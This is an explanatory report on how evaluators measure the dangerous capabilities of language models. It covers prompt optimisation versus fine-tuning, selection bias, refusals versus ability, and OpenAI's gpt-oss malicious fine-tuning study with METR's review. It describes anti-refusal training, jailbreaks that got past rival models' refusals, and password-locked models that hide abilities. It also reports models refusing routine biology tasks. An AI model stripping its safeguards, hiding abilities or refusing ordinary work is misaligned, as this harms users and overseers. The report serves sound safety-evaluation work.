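Effort is hard to match because it has no single unit. The evaluator could give both methods the same example questions, the same number of graded attempts or the same amount of money, but matching one of these usually leaves the others unequal. The best choice depends on which kind of attacker the evaluation is about. For a lone attacker, money and working hours are the natural limits. For a well-funded group, the number of good training examples may matter more.

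The gains also depend on the evaluator's total effort. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often improved it, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, were better than the version they were meant to replace. Doubling a search like this might add little while doubling the training data adds a lot, or the reverse. An evaluator can check by measuring each gain at two or three levels of effort. This can be inexpensive for short tasks. The 141 optimisation runs and 24 baseline evaluations in the chess comparison cost around $800.

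The default prompt also needs some effort. AISI's elicitation protocol calls for an appropriate baseline, a pilot study and a check for egregious failures. Suppose the default prompt in the running example described the answer format badly, which lowered the starting weights' score by 10 points. The optimised prompt and the fine-tuning would each fix this problem, so both gains would include the same 10 points. With a clear default prompt, the first cell would score 30%, the gains would be 15 and 20 points, and the interaction would be −5 instead of −15, so the badly worded instruction would account for two-thirds of the apparent overlap. Refusals in the first cell can have the same effect.

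### Holding the other conditions fixed

The tools, scaffold, inference compute, number of attempts, grading rules and safeguards should be the same in all four cells. If the evaluator adds web search when switching to the optimised prompt, for example, the prompt gain includes whatever web search contributes. The International Network's guidance advises evaluators to record the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on or off.

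Cells run with identical settings can still use different amounts of computation. In the chess comparison, prompt optimisation raised the cost of running the evaluation for every model but one. Part of a prompt gain may therefore come from longer answers, which an attacker might also get by raising the reasoning effort. Fine-tuning can change answer length too. The evaluator can set the same token limit for every cell, report how many tokens each cell used, and, if the difference is large, repeat the default-prompt cells with a higher limit.

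Evaluators who change the weights often also change the system that runs them. For example, they might query the starting weights through a company's service but run the tuned weights on rented hardware. The International Network warns that providers can serve the same model with different context lengths (how much text it can take in at once) or at lower numerical precision, which saves memory but can reduce quality. Such differences would inflate the measured gain from fine-tuning or hide some of it. Running the starting weights on the same system as the tuned ones avoids this problem.

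Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Lowering it can change the expected score and can even increase the remaining noise.

### What the training data contain

Fine-tuning gains depend on how closely the training examples resemble the test. If the two share questions, the model can memorise answers. The International Network warns that even without shared questions, a model trained on a benchmark's format may score higher than it would on unfamiliar material. On the virology test, a few hundred training examples could teach a model to judge each statement separately, which would raise its score without teaching it any virology. A good prompt could tell the model to do the same, so the gains from prompting and fine-tuning would overlap.

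An evaluator can test this with a second set of questions that differ from the training data in topic or format. If fine-tuning adds 30 points on familiar questions and 12 on unfamiliar ones, much of the larger gain depends on the questions' resemblance to the training data. A prompt that contains worked examples needs the same check. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes such a test for prompts, with a final evaluation of 500 tasks on 254 topics, none of which had appeared during the prompt search.

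The source of the training answers matters as well, and here the prompt can leak into the weights. Soylu and colleagues had no hand-written solutions to train on, so they used the model's own successful answers. In the version that begins with a prompt search, their procedure has these steps:

1. Run the model with the optimised prompt on the training questions.
2. Keep the attempts that reached the correct final answer.
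3. Replace the optimised prompt in each record with the plain prompt.
4. Fine-tune the weights on the resulting pairs of plain prompts and good answers.

The third step trains the model to respond to a plain prompt as it did to the optimised one. This is sensible if the aim is a high score, but in a four-cell comparison it moves some of the prompt's gain into the weights. The score for tuned weights with the default prompt rises, and the evaluator credits fine-tuning, although part of the improvement came from a better prompt. The optimised prompt then adds less in the fourth cell, and the interaction becomes more negative.

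Generating the training answers with the default prompt avoids the leak but yields fewer correct answers to train on. At the accuracies in the running example, 1,000 training questions would yield about 200 correct answers with the default prompt and 450 with the optimised one. When Soylu and colleagues tested Llama 2 on the iris task, the model scored 0% with the plain prompt and produced too few correct answers to train on. Answers written by experts or by a different model would avoid both problems, if the evaluator can get them. An evaluator who wants only the highest score that a holder of the weights could reach can generate the data with the optimised prompt, but should not then describe the difference in scores as the effect of fine-tuning alone.

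### Separate questions for exploring, tuning and evaluating

Fine-tuning, like a prompt search, needs different questions from those that produce the final scores. The International Network recommends dividing a test into three sets with no questions in common:

- An exploratory set of about two to five questions, which the evaluator reads closely to see how the model behaves and to catch faults in the instructions.
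- A tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the questions, for trying prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, the remaining 20 to 30%, which the evaluator uses once tuning is complete and does not look at before then.

In the four-cell comparison, any training examples taken from the test also come from the tuning set, and all four cells use the same evaluation set. The tuning set may need to be divided further. For a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Soylu and colleagues drew worked examples for the prompt from 100 training questions, used a separate 250 to choose among candidate prompts, and kept 1,319 other questions for the final test.

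The separation matters even when nobody intends to cheat. An automatic prompt optimiser usually sees the questions the model got wrong, and *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) points out that the optimiser could paste them, or paraphrases of them, into the prompt.

Splitting a small test makes its results much less precise. If an evaluator kept 30% of 107 virology questions for the final evaluation, 32 would remain. At the scores in the running example, the interaction's standard error would then be about 17 points with separate questions in each cell. An evaluation set of 200 would require between about 670 and 1,000 questions in total. The International Network presents its percentages as a starting point, because the absolute size of each set is usually what matters. An evaluator could tune on other, cheaper questions about the same subject and keep all the scarce expert questions for the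 evaluation, but prompts and weights tuned on somewhat different questions may do less well on the expert ones.

### The error from choosing the best prompt

Separate evaluation questions also prevent a less obvious mistake, which arises whenever someone picks the best of several noisy scores. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 questions. All 20 are equally good, with a true accuracy of 45%, and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. Some prompts score below 45% by bad luck and others score above it by good luck. The evaluator picks the highest score, so the choice favours luck. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected highest of 20 lies about 1.87 standard errors above the truth:

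1.87 × 5 ≈ 9 points

The winning prompt appears to score 54%, but it is no better than the other 19, and its expected score on fresh questions is 45%. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes this bias as a general problem when people select the best-performing candidate and then report its observed performance.

More candidates make the error larger, though slowly. The multiplier is about 1.03 for 4 prompts and 1.77 for 16. Real prompts also differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually real. If true accuracies vary between prompts with standard deviation s, and measurement errors have standard deviation e, a formula that Hu and Tang derive gives the expected overstatement for K prompts as

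κ_K × e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ_K is the multiplier. With 20 prompts and both s and e equal to 5 points, the winner's score is about 6.6 points too high, even though the winner really is better than the average prompt by the same amount. Scoring all the prompts on the same questions also reduces the error, because a sample of easy questions raises every score and does not affect which prompt wins. Only the noise that differs between prompts counts towards e.

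Reporting the winning prompt's selection score of 54% instead of 45% would raise the prompt gain in the four-cell comparison from 25 to 34 points. If the other three cells were measured correctly, the interaction would change from −15 to −24, so the gains would seem to overlap more than they do. If the evaluator also ran a new prompt search on the tuned weights and reported that winner's selection score, the errors would roughly cancel in the interaction, but the joint gain would be about 9 points too large. The same error can occur with fine-tuning when the evaluator picks the best of several training runs or saved checkpoints.

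Hu and Tang measured the problem in a preregistered study. After repeated rounds of rewriting and selection on 16 questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. They also found the problem in two established prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. With 16 validation questions, the reported gain was too large by up to 26 points for GEPA and up to 7 for MIPROv2.

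Other work shows smaller gaps in the same direction. Across 17 edited prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 on the test questions. Validation accuracy improved for 12 of the prompts, but three of those did worse on the test questions. In the deep-research study, the gain was smaller on the 500 held-out tasks than on the 24 tasks used in the search. The study attributes the difference to selection on a small sample with a noisy grader.

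Fresh questions remove the bias on average but leave ordinary sampling noise. When Hu and Tang rescored the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions, the estimated gain was right on average but typically off by about 6 points in any single case. If a test is too small to split, Zrnic and Fithian offer a statistical correction that gives a valid interval for the winner from the original data. Readers need to know how many prompts were tried to judge how much of the winning score is luck. The International Network asks evaluators to keep records of every setting they tried and discarded, which would help readers make this judgment.

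## Gains from fewer refusals and gains in ability

A fine-tuned model can score higher than the starting model without being better at virology or hacking. The training may have made it answer questions it used to refuse, or write its answers in a form that the grading software can read. An evaluator who compares only the scores before and after fine-tuning attributes the whole gain to fine-tuning, and may conclude that the training taught the model something dangerous.

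### Compliance, format and ability

On a test where each answer is right or wrong, the score is the product of three shares:

S = c × f × a

Here c is the share of questions that the model tries to answer, f is the share of those answers that the grader can read, and a is the share of readable answers that are correct. In the invented example below, fine-tuning removes every refusal and every formatting error but leaves a unchanged.

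| | Starting weights | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model tries to answer (c) | 50% | 100% |
| Answers the grader can read (f) | 90% | 100% |
| Readable answers that are correct (a) | 60% | 60% |
| Score (S) | 27% | 60% |

The score more than doubles, although the model gets the same proportion of its readable answers right. Because the shares multiply, the split of the 33-point gain between refusals and format depends on the order of the calculation. If the evaluator removes the refusals first, they account for 27 points and the format for 6. In the other order, the format accounts for 3 points and the refusals for 30.

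Refusals can also hide a real improvement. If training raised a from 60% to 80% but left refusals and formatting errors unchanged, the score would rise only from 27% to 36%.

When a model refuses every question, c is 0 and the score is 0 for any value of a. The test then provides no answers from which to estimate the model's ability, and the model could have scored anything from 0 to 100% if it had answered readably. The range is narrower when a model refuses only some questions. The starting model in the example got 27% of the questions right, refused 50% and gave unreadable answers to 5%, so it could have scored anything from 27% to 82% if it had answered every question readably.

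### Scoring only the answers the model gives

An evaluator can leave out the refused questions and report *a* instead of *S*. LatchBio, a biology software company, scores AI agents this way on 111 tasks about biological function. It counts only attempts it can grade, and pass rates ranged from 25.4% to 50.3% across 22 combinations of model and scaffold.

This removes the zeros, but the questions that a model answers may not be typical of the whole test. A model might refuse the most advanced questions because they look the most dangerous, and its score on the rest would then be too high. The bias could also go the other way. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* includes 61 routine tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many configurations refused routine tasks at least as often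 as hazardous ones, so an evaluator can't assume that models refuse more often when a question is more dangerous or difficult.

SecureBio met this problem when it tested a pre-release model on questions about human pathogens and molecular biology. After SecureBio corrected for refusals, the new model beat every earlier one except Opus 4 and GPT-5.4. Those two refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but scored higher on the ones they answered. They may be better, or they may have answered easier questions. The molecular biology test has 200 questions, so a model that refused 90% of them would answer only 20, and a score of 70% on 20 answers has a standard error of about 10 points.

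A model can refuse without saying so, by answering politely but leaving out the details the grader wants. The grader will mark the answer wrong, and the missing points then count against a, although the cause is refusal. Comparing the model with a version that doesn't refuse avoids many of these difficulties, since both versions are tested on the full set of questions.

### Helpful-only models as the middle condition

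To avoid refusals, evaluators use a helpful-only model, which SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also calls "railfree". The report makes clear that switching off a company's filters isn't enough, because the model itself must have no learned tendency to refuse.

The helpful-only model comes between the released model and the fully tuned model, which the evaluator has also trained on the dangerous domain. If the released, helpful-only and fully tuned models score R, H and D respectively, then H − R estimates the gain from compliance and D − H estimates the gain from domain training. Without H, an evaluator has only D − R, which combines the two gains.

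The accuracy of the split depends on the quality of the helpful-only model. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that some existing helpful-only models comply incompletely with harmful requests, express regret after answering, or behave badly in areas unrelated to the training. Simple anti-refusal training, which rewards or demonstrates compliance with harmful prompts, often produced many of the same faults. If H still includes some refusals, the evaluator will underestimate the compliance gain and credit the remainder to domain training. H will also be too low if the anti-refusal training damaged the model.

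On a test where the released model never refuses, compliance cannot improve, so H should equal R apart from noise. If H were clearly lower than R, that would suggest that the anti-refusal training had reduced the model's ability.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI ran this three-stage comparison before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They use the term "malicious fine-tuning" for training the model as an attacker would.

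Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, data from the relevant field and a computing budget of several million dollars, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they further trained a near-final version of gpt-oss with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, using the model's highest reasoning setting throughout.

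The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals of these prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In the second stage, Wallace and colleagues trained separate biology and cyber versions. They trained the biology version to search the web while reasoning and gave it questions from public, internal and synthetic sources. They trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in a command-line environment with a browser.

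The study varied weights and tools but did not search for a better prompt for gpt-oss. It therefore does not measure a gain from prompting that could be compared with the gain from fine-tuning, but it does show what the fine-tuning gain consists of.

### Biology: where the gains came from

The study used four main biology tests:

- Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that people outside the field would struggle to find.
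- Gryphon Free Response asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, which a language model grades. The approximate expert score is 20%.
- ProtocolQA describes a failed experiment and asks for the error in a published laboratory procedure. The expert baseline is 54%.
- TroubleshootingBench asks similar questions about 52 procedures that nobody has published. The 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%.

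| Condition | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss | 68.0% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Anti-refusal training | 67.0% | 62.5% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Anti-refusal training and browsing | 75.4% | 66.9% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Anti-refusal training, browsing and extra biology data | 75.7% | 71.5% | 28.2% | 25.7% |

The original model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused. With anti-refusal training alone, it scored 62.5%, about three times the expert estimate. An evaluator who saw only the first and last rows would report that fine-tuning raised the score by 71.5 points. The middle rows show that compliance accounts for 62.5 of those points, browsing for 4.4, and the extra biology data for 4.6.

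Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to anti-refusal training and browsing. This holds for the four tests combined, but the entire gain from anti-refusal training comes from Gryphon Free Response, the only test with substantial refusals by the original model. On the other three, anti-refusal training changed the score by between −4.0 and +0.7 points. Browsing then added an average of 4.1 points to those three scores, and the extra biology data added 1.3.

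ProtocolQA also provides the check on the helpful-only model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms that the model never refused its questions, yet the score fell from 26.5% to 22.5% after anti-refusal training. The drop may be slight damage or chance, since the test has 108 questions and each score has a standard error of about 4 points. The gains on TroubleshootingBench are even less certain. They total 2.7 points, and a score near 25% on 52 questions has a standard error of about 6 points.

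The results do not isolate the effect of format, the third component. The extra training data included multiple-choice questions, which could have taught the model both some biology and how to handle that kind of test. On Tacit Knowledge, the multiple-choice test in the table, the extra data added only 0.3 points, so any effect of format was small or something else offset it.

OpenAI had reduced the amount of biology in gpt-oss's pretraining data. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested whether this had made the model worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Differences in willingness to answer could have been mistaken for differences in knowledge, so they gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss. The two models then performed similarly, which suggests that reducing the data had little effect on performance in these tests.

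### What the browsing gain contains

The browsing row is hard to interpret because Wallace and colleagues both trained the model to use the browser and let it browse during the test. The original gpt-oss could already use a browser, so part of the gain might have appeared without new training.

Another 2 × 2 comparison would separate the effect of the browser from the effect of training the model to use it, by testing the anti-refusal weights and the browser-trained weights with the browser off and on. If the browser added 8 points to the anti-refusal weights on Tacit Knowledge, anyone who downloaded the model and connected it to a search engine could get the gain. If the browser helped only after the training, only people able to train the model could get the gain, at least until someone shared the tuned weights.

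A browser also changes what a biology score measures. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management (2026)* describes an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues with a model that knew little about biological threats. The model could still answer questions about them effectively when it was given a text that contained the answer, such as a textbook or a scientific paper. A higher score with browsing may therefore come from finding and reading sources, without any more knowledge in the weights. An attacker benefits either way, but only a filter on the training data would be expected to affect the knowledge in the weights.

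Browsing can also let a model look up the test itself. For ProtocolQA and a virology test, OpenAI blocked websites that might reveal the answers, used a classifier to flag signs of cheating, and reviewed every flagged run by hand.

### Cyber: a model that did not refuse

The original gpt-oss never refused on the cyber tests, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. The main comparison used professional-level capture-the-flag challenges that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of the training data. Cyber training appeared to raise the score slightly, but the change was within the confidence intervals. In the model card's version of the test, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, the cyber-trained model scored 3 percentage points below OpenAI's o3.

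The team also tested the models on five cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. Without hints, every model scored 0%, whether or not it had cyber training.

Browsing contributed little. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and the browser turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from weaknesses that affect all kinds of long tasks. The model spent too long on slow commands, gave up on promising approaches, guessed the flag, or made tool calls that the software could not parse. These formatting errors persisted despite the extra training.

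Three further methods produced gains of at most four percentage points:

- supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, including a version in which gpt-oss first reworded the examples
- asking the model for several possible next commands and having it choose the best
- giving the model more attempts at each challenge.

To estimate how far more attempts could go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the success rate after k attempts:

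pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The exponent α allows for a model that keeps failing in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a smaller value means each retry helps less. On this curve, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. The paper calls this a naive estimate. A well-resourced group searching open-source code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

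These results are good evidence that this particular training did little for cyber capability, but weaker evidence that no training would do much. Wallace and colleagues say they might have fallen short of the maximum because their data were small in scale and included no real-world examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities, and because their scaffold was basic. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss extensively on general agentic tasks before the study began, which left less for the new training to add.

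### The unequal comparison with other open models

OpenAI also wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would make dangerous capability more widely available than it already was. Wallace and colleagues therefore tested three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. None received anti-refusal training, domain training or a browser. When a model refused, the team used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) and kept sampling until it complied.

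On Gryphon Free Response, the jailbroken models scored between 66.6% and 76.8%, above the 62.5% that gpt-oss reached after anti-refusal training. So a prompt can also remove refusals, without access to the weights. In a four-cell comparison, the effects of a jailbreak and anti-refusal training would overlap heavily, because whichever was applied second would have few refusals left to remove.

The unequal treatment probably makes the competing models look weaker than they are, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Fully tuned gpt-oss scored 75.7% on Tacit Knowledge and DeepSeek scored 68.7%. The browsing step alone added 8.4 points to gpt-oss's score, so giving DeepSeek a browser might have closed the gap.

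This bias is on the cautious side for the release decision. If an untrained rival without a browser comes close to gpt-oss, a trained rival would probably come at least as close. Two of the tests were less reassuring, because gpt-oss led even without extra training. It scored 26.5% on ProtocolQA, against 23.8% for the best rival, and 23.0% on TroubleshootingBench, against 18.4%. Wallace and colleagues found the TroubleshootingBench difference statistically significant. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

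SecureBio ran four further biology tests. On average, the tuned versions of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI cautions that the browsing software used for DeepSeek makes this comparison somewhat uncertain.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the method before it finished the experiments. METR (2025) published an account of its review in October 2025. METR had seen an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the same procedure on o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent.

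One of the six recommendations was to publish refusal rates before and after the malicious fine-tuning and to specify which failures came from refusal and which from lack of capability. OpenAI responded by including results for a version given only anti-refusal training and explaining how it trained that version. Without these results, readers could not tell that 62.5 of the 71.5 points on Gryphon Free Response came from compliance.

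Another urgent recommendation was to train on material closer to ProtocolQA. The reasoning was that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a model that also passed ProtocolQA might seem to qualify for OpenAI's "High" category. OpenAI added a synthetic set of laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors. It also fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reran all the models.

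METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI told METR that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Across all 17 recommendations, METR's table shows eight as implemented, while OpenAI counted nine, possibly because it included the partly addressed one.

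OpenAI declined a suggestion from the reviewers, also about refusals, to calculate what an attacker could achieve by using a closed model for most questions and an open model for the ones the closed model refused. In OpenAI's past testing, closed models had refused hardly any of these questions outside the Gryphon set, so it expected to learn little. That reasoning depends on the tests being harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. A closed model might refuse much more of a real attack plan, and an open model that filled those gaps could then matter more than its own scores suggest.

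METR's review was narrow and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval of the text before publication, and could recommend only actions that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days.

### How the results have aged

The gpt-oss figures compare the model with its rivals as of summer 2025. The study's main point of comparison, o3, is much less useful now because OpenAI's newer models scored far higher on capture-the-flag tests later that year, according to the company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* puts open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so the small cyber gain for gpt-oss is a poor guide to what training would add to a current open model.

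Testing more than the released version has lasted better. The Singapore Consensus says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider malicious fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* explains that attackers can remove an open model's safeguards much more easily than a closed model's, so a low score due to refusals is especially uninformative for an open release.

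Evaluators now test helpful-only versions of closed models too. In 2026, SecureBio tested both the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol and a railfree version of the same checkpoint.

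## Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

Suppose a model never refuses a question and always answers in a readable form, yet fine-tuning still raises its score from 20% to 50%. The training may have revealed an ability already latent in the weights, or it may have taught the model something it lacked. Evaluators want to know which, because an attacker usually needs less data and skill to bring out an existing ability than to create a new one.

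### Definitions and hard cases

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. If the task is to translate single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French-English dictionary.

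Greenblatt and colleagues apply this definition only to prompts, but the dictionary example also applies to training data. Fine-tuning reveals an ability if the examples only direct the model towards something it can already do, and teaches one if they supply the missing knowledge or skill.

Fine-tuning clearly reveals an ability, rather than teaching it, when the model learns only the answer format. If a model works out the right option but writes a paragraph when the grading requires a letter, training on a few correctly formatted examples will raise its score, and so would a clearer prompt.

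Evaluators can also tell fairly easily when fine-tuning has taught a model new facts. Suppose a developer removed a family of laboratory methods from the pretraining data, and an evaluator then fine-tunes the model on 500 questions and answers about those methods. If the model improves only on facts in those examples, fine-tuning taught it those facts. If it improves just as much on methods the examples never mention, it probably had some of the knowledge already.

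A model whose rare successes become frequent is harder to classify. Suppose it solves a hacking challenge in 1% of attempts before training and 60% afterwards. Even before training, an attacker with 100 independent attempts had a 63% chance of at least one success and would know when an attempt had worked, so for that attacker the ability was already present. But a novice who gets one answer and can't check it gains substantially from the training.

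The results in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) make the boundary between revealing and teaching look even less sharp. The researchers tested saved checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of small open models, on school mathematics and general knowledge. The weaker checkpoints scored no better than chance when prompted with worked examples, but some beat chance after fine-tuning. With more fine-tuning data, still weaker checkpoints beat chance too. If one checkpoint needs 300 examples to beat chance and a slightly weaker one needs 600, no particular number of examples separates revealing an ability from teaching it.

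A rise in accuracy alone can't show whether fine-tuning taught a model an ability or revealed one it already had. On a test with four options, a model that lacks the knowledge scores about 25%, and a model that has the knowledge but misunderstands the task may score the same. Enough training could bring both to 70%.

### Excess description length

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much the model had to learn to reach its final score. Their metric, excess description length (EDL), estimates how much predictive information training puts into the weights.

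The calculation uses the model's loss on each training example just before the model trains on it. For example i, with question xᵢ and correct answer yᵢ, the loss in bits is

ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) = −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where θᵢ₋₁ is the weights after the previous examples and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If that probability is 1/8, the loss is 3 bits. The sum of these losses over the first pass through all n examples is the prequential minimum description length:

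MDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ)

It equals the number of bits someone would need to send all the answers to a person who has the questions and an identical copy of the model, and who trains that copy along the way. When training is complete, including any further passes, the evaluator measures the final model's average loss on new examples, L_test(θ*). The definition is then

EDL = MDL − n × L_test(θ*)

The first term measures how unpredictable the answers were during training, and the second measures how unpredictable the same number of new answers is after training. If the training answers are random, the model can memorise them, but this doesn't help it predict new ones, so the expected EDL is zero.

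Donoway and colleagues illustrate the measure with toy models. In one, the model can already follow eight rules and only has to learn which one the task calls for. Each rule gives a different answer to the first training question, so the model gives each answer a probability of 1/8 and has a loss of 3 bits. The correct answer identifies the rule, and from then on the model predicts every answer with certainty. The EDL is 3 − 1 × 0 = 3 bits. If the answers were only yes or no, each could provide at most 1 bit, so the model would need at least three examples to identify the rule, and the EDL would still be 3 bits.

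In another toy model, the task consists of K unrelated concepts, and the model learns each one from a single example. If learning a concept reduces its loss by Δ bits, then after n randomly chosen examples

EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

Suppose there are 100 concepts, each with 16 equally likely answers until the model learns it, so Δ is 4 bits. The table compares the EDL per training example in the two cases.

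| Training examples | Choosing among 8 known rules | Learning 100 new concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 179 | 0.02 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.003 bits | 0.4 bits |

When the model only has to choose a rule, the total stays at 3 bits and the amount per example falls from the start. When it has to learn the concepts, the total approaches 400 bits, and the amount per example rises until there are about 1.79 times as many examples as concepts. It rises because a model that has learned only ten of 100 concepts still predicts new questions poorly. Donoway and colleagues therefore treat a steady fall as a sign that fine-tuning revealed an ability, and an initial rise as a sign that it taught one.

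They report the same contrast in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. When they first taught a model a component skill, fine-tuning on the target task looked like revealing an ability instead of teaching it, and the information thresholds they measured fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is better evidence than the curves alone, because the experimenters controlled whether the model had the skill.

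The measure would be difficult to use in dangerous-capability evaluations for several reasons. The result depends on the training method as well as the model, so evaluators can compare models only if they train them the same way. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Learning the answer format can also produce a burst of early progress that looks like fine-tuning revealing an existing ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. This is simple for multiple-choice questions but harder for a long answer about virology, where knowledge and style are mixed throughout.

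EDL also averages over the whole test. If training reduces the loss by 2 bits on the 5% of questions about a critical step, the average improvement is only 0.1 bits, although those questions might matter most to an attacker. And a low EDL can mean that training failed, so evaluators need to read it alongside the change in score.

### Giving every model the same practice

Another approach, train-before-test, compares models after giving them all the same task training, rather than measuring what training adds to one model. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, credit the method to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. One model may outscore another because its developer happened to train it on similar tasks, and the shared training is meant to remove most of that advantage. Any gap that remains is better evidence of a difference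 in ability.

The original method uses supervised fine-tuning, so it needs suitable training examples, and the choice of examples can change the result. Wang and Heckel trained the same small mathematics model separately on about 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on one mathematics test varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. No good training set exists for some tests.

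Their variant needs no training set, although it still uses one question with a known answer. It has two stages:

1. Reinforcement learning on the single labelled question gets the model used to the form of the task.
2. The model answers the test questions repeatedly without an answer key, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that agree with its own most common answer.

Training on the test questions could inflate the scores, so Wang and Heckel repeated the procedure with half the questions and tested the models on the other half. The scores on the two halves were very close. The choice of labelled question made less than 1% difference.

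They then applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published scores, the fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. After the same practice, the gap almost vanished. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. This fits the dictionary example, since a stronger model's answers can supply what the weaker model lacks.

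The result suggests that the fine-tuning mostly revealed existing ability. Apart from one answer, the second procedure could not have given the pretrained-only model any mathematics it lacked. The practice may still have improved its reasoning, so equal scores afterwards do not prove that the model could reason equally well beforehand. Differences in test conditions may also account for part of the change, because the 27-point figure comes from scores in the models' original papers, whereas Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves.

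The method could be useful for unfamiliar professional tasks. On a test of clinical diagnosis, Wang and Heckel found that pretrained-only models scored poorly at first and about as well as human doctors after practice. But majority voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as a diagnosis or a multiple-choice letter, so it would not work directly for an open-ended laboratory plan. It can also reinforce mistakes, because a model's most common answer to a hard question may be wrong.

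### Whether reinforcement learning widens ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. Running many attempts at each problem would, in principle, show which is true. The table gives the chance of at least one success when the attempts are independent.

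| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If training raises a model's chance of success per attempt from 1% to 50%, the improvement is very large when the model gets one attempt and almost disappears when it gets 1,000. A model that starts at 0.001% looks almost the same as one that can never succeed, even after 1,000 attempts.

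Several findings in mathematics support the narrower view. Wang and Heckel summarise Yue and colleagues as arguing that the gains from reinforcement learning come from better sampling and that it introduces no new reasoning patterns. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models already fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning gain little from more reinforcement learning, whereas pretrained-only models gain a lot. Wang and Heckel themselves found that a little practice brought the pretrained-only model close to most of the specialised ones.

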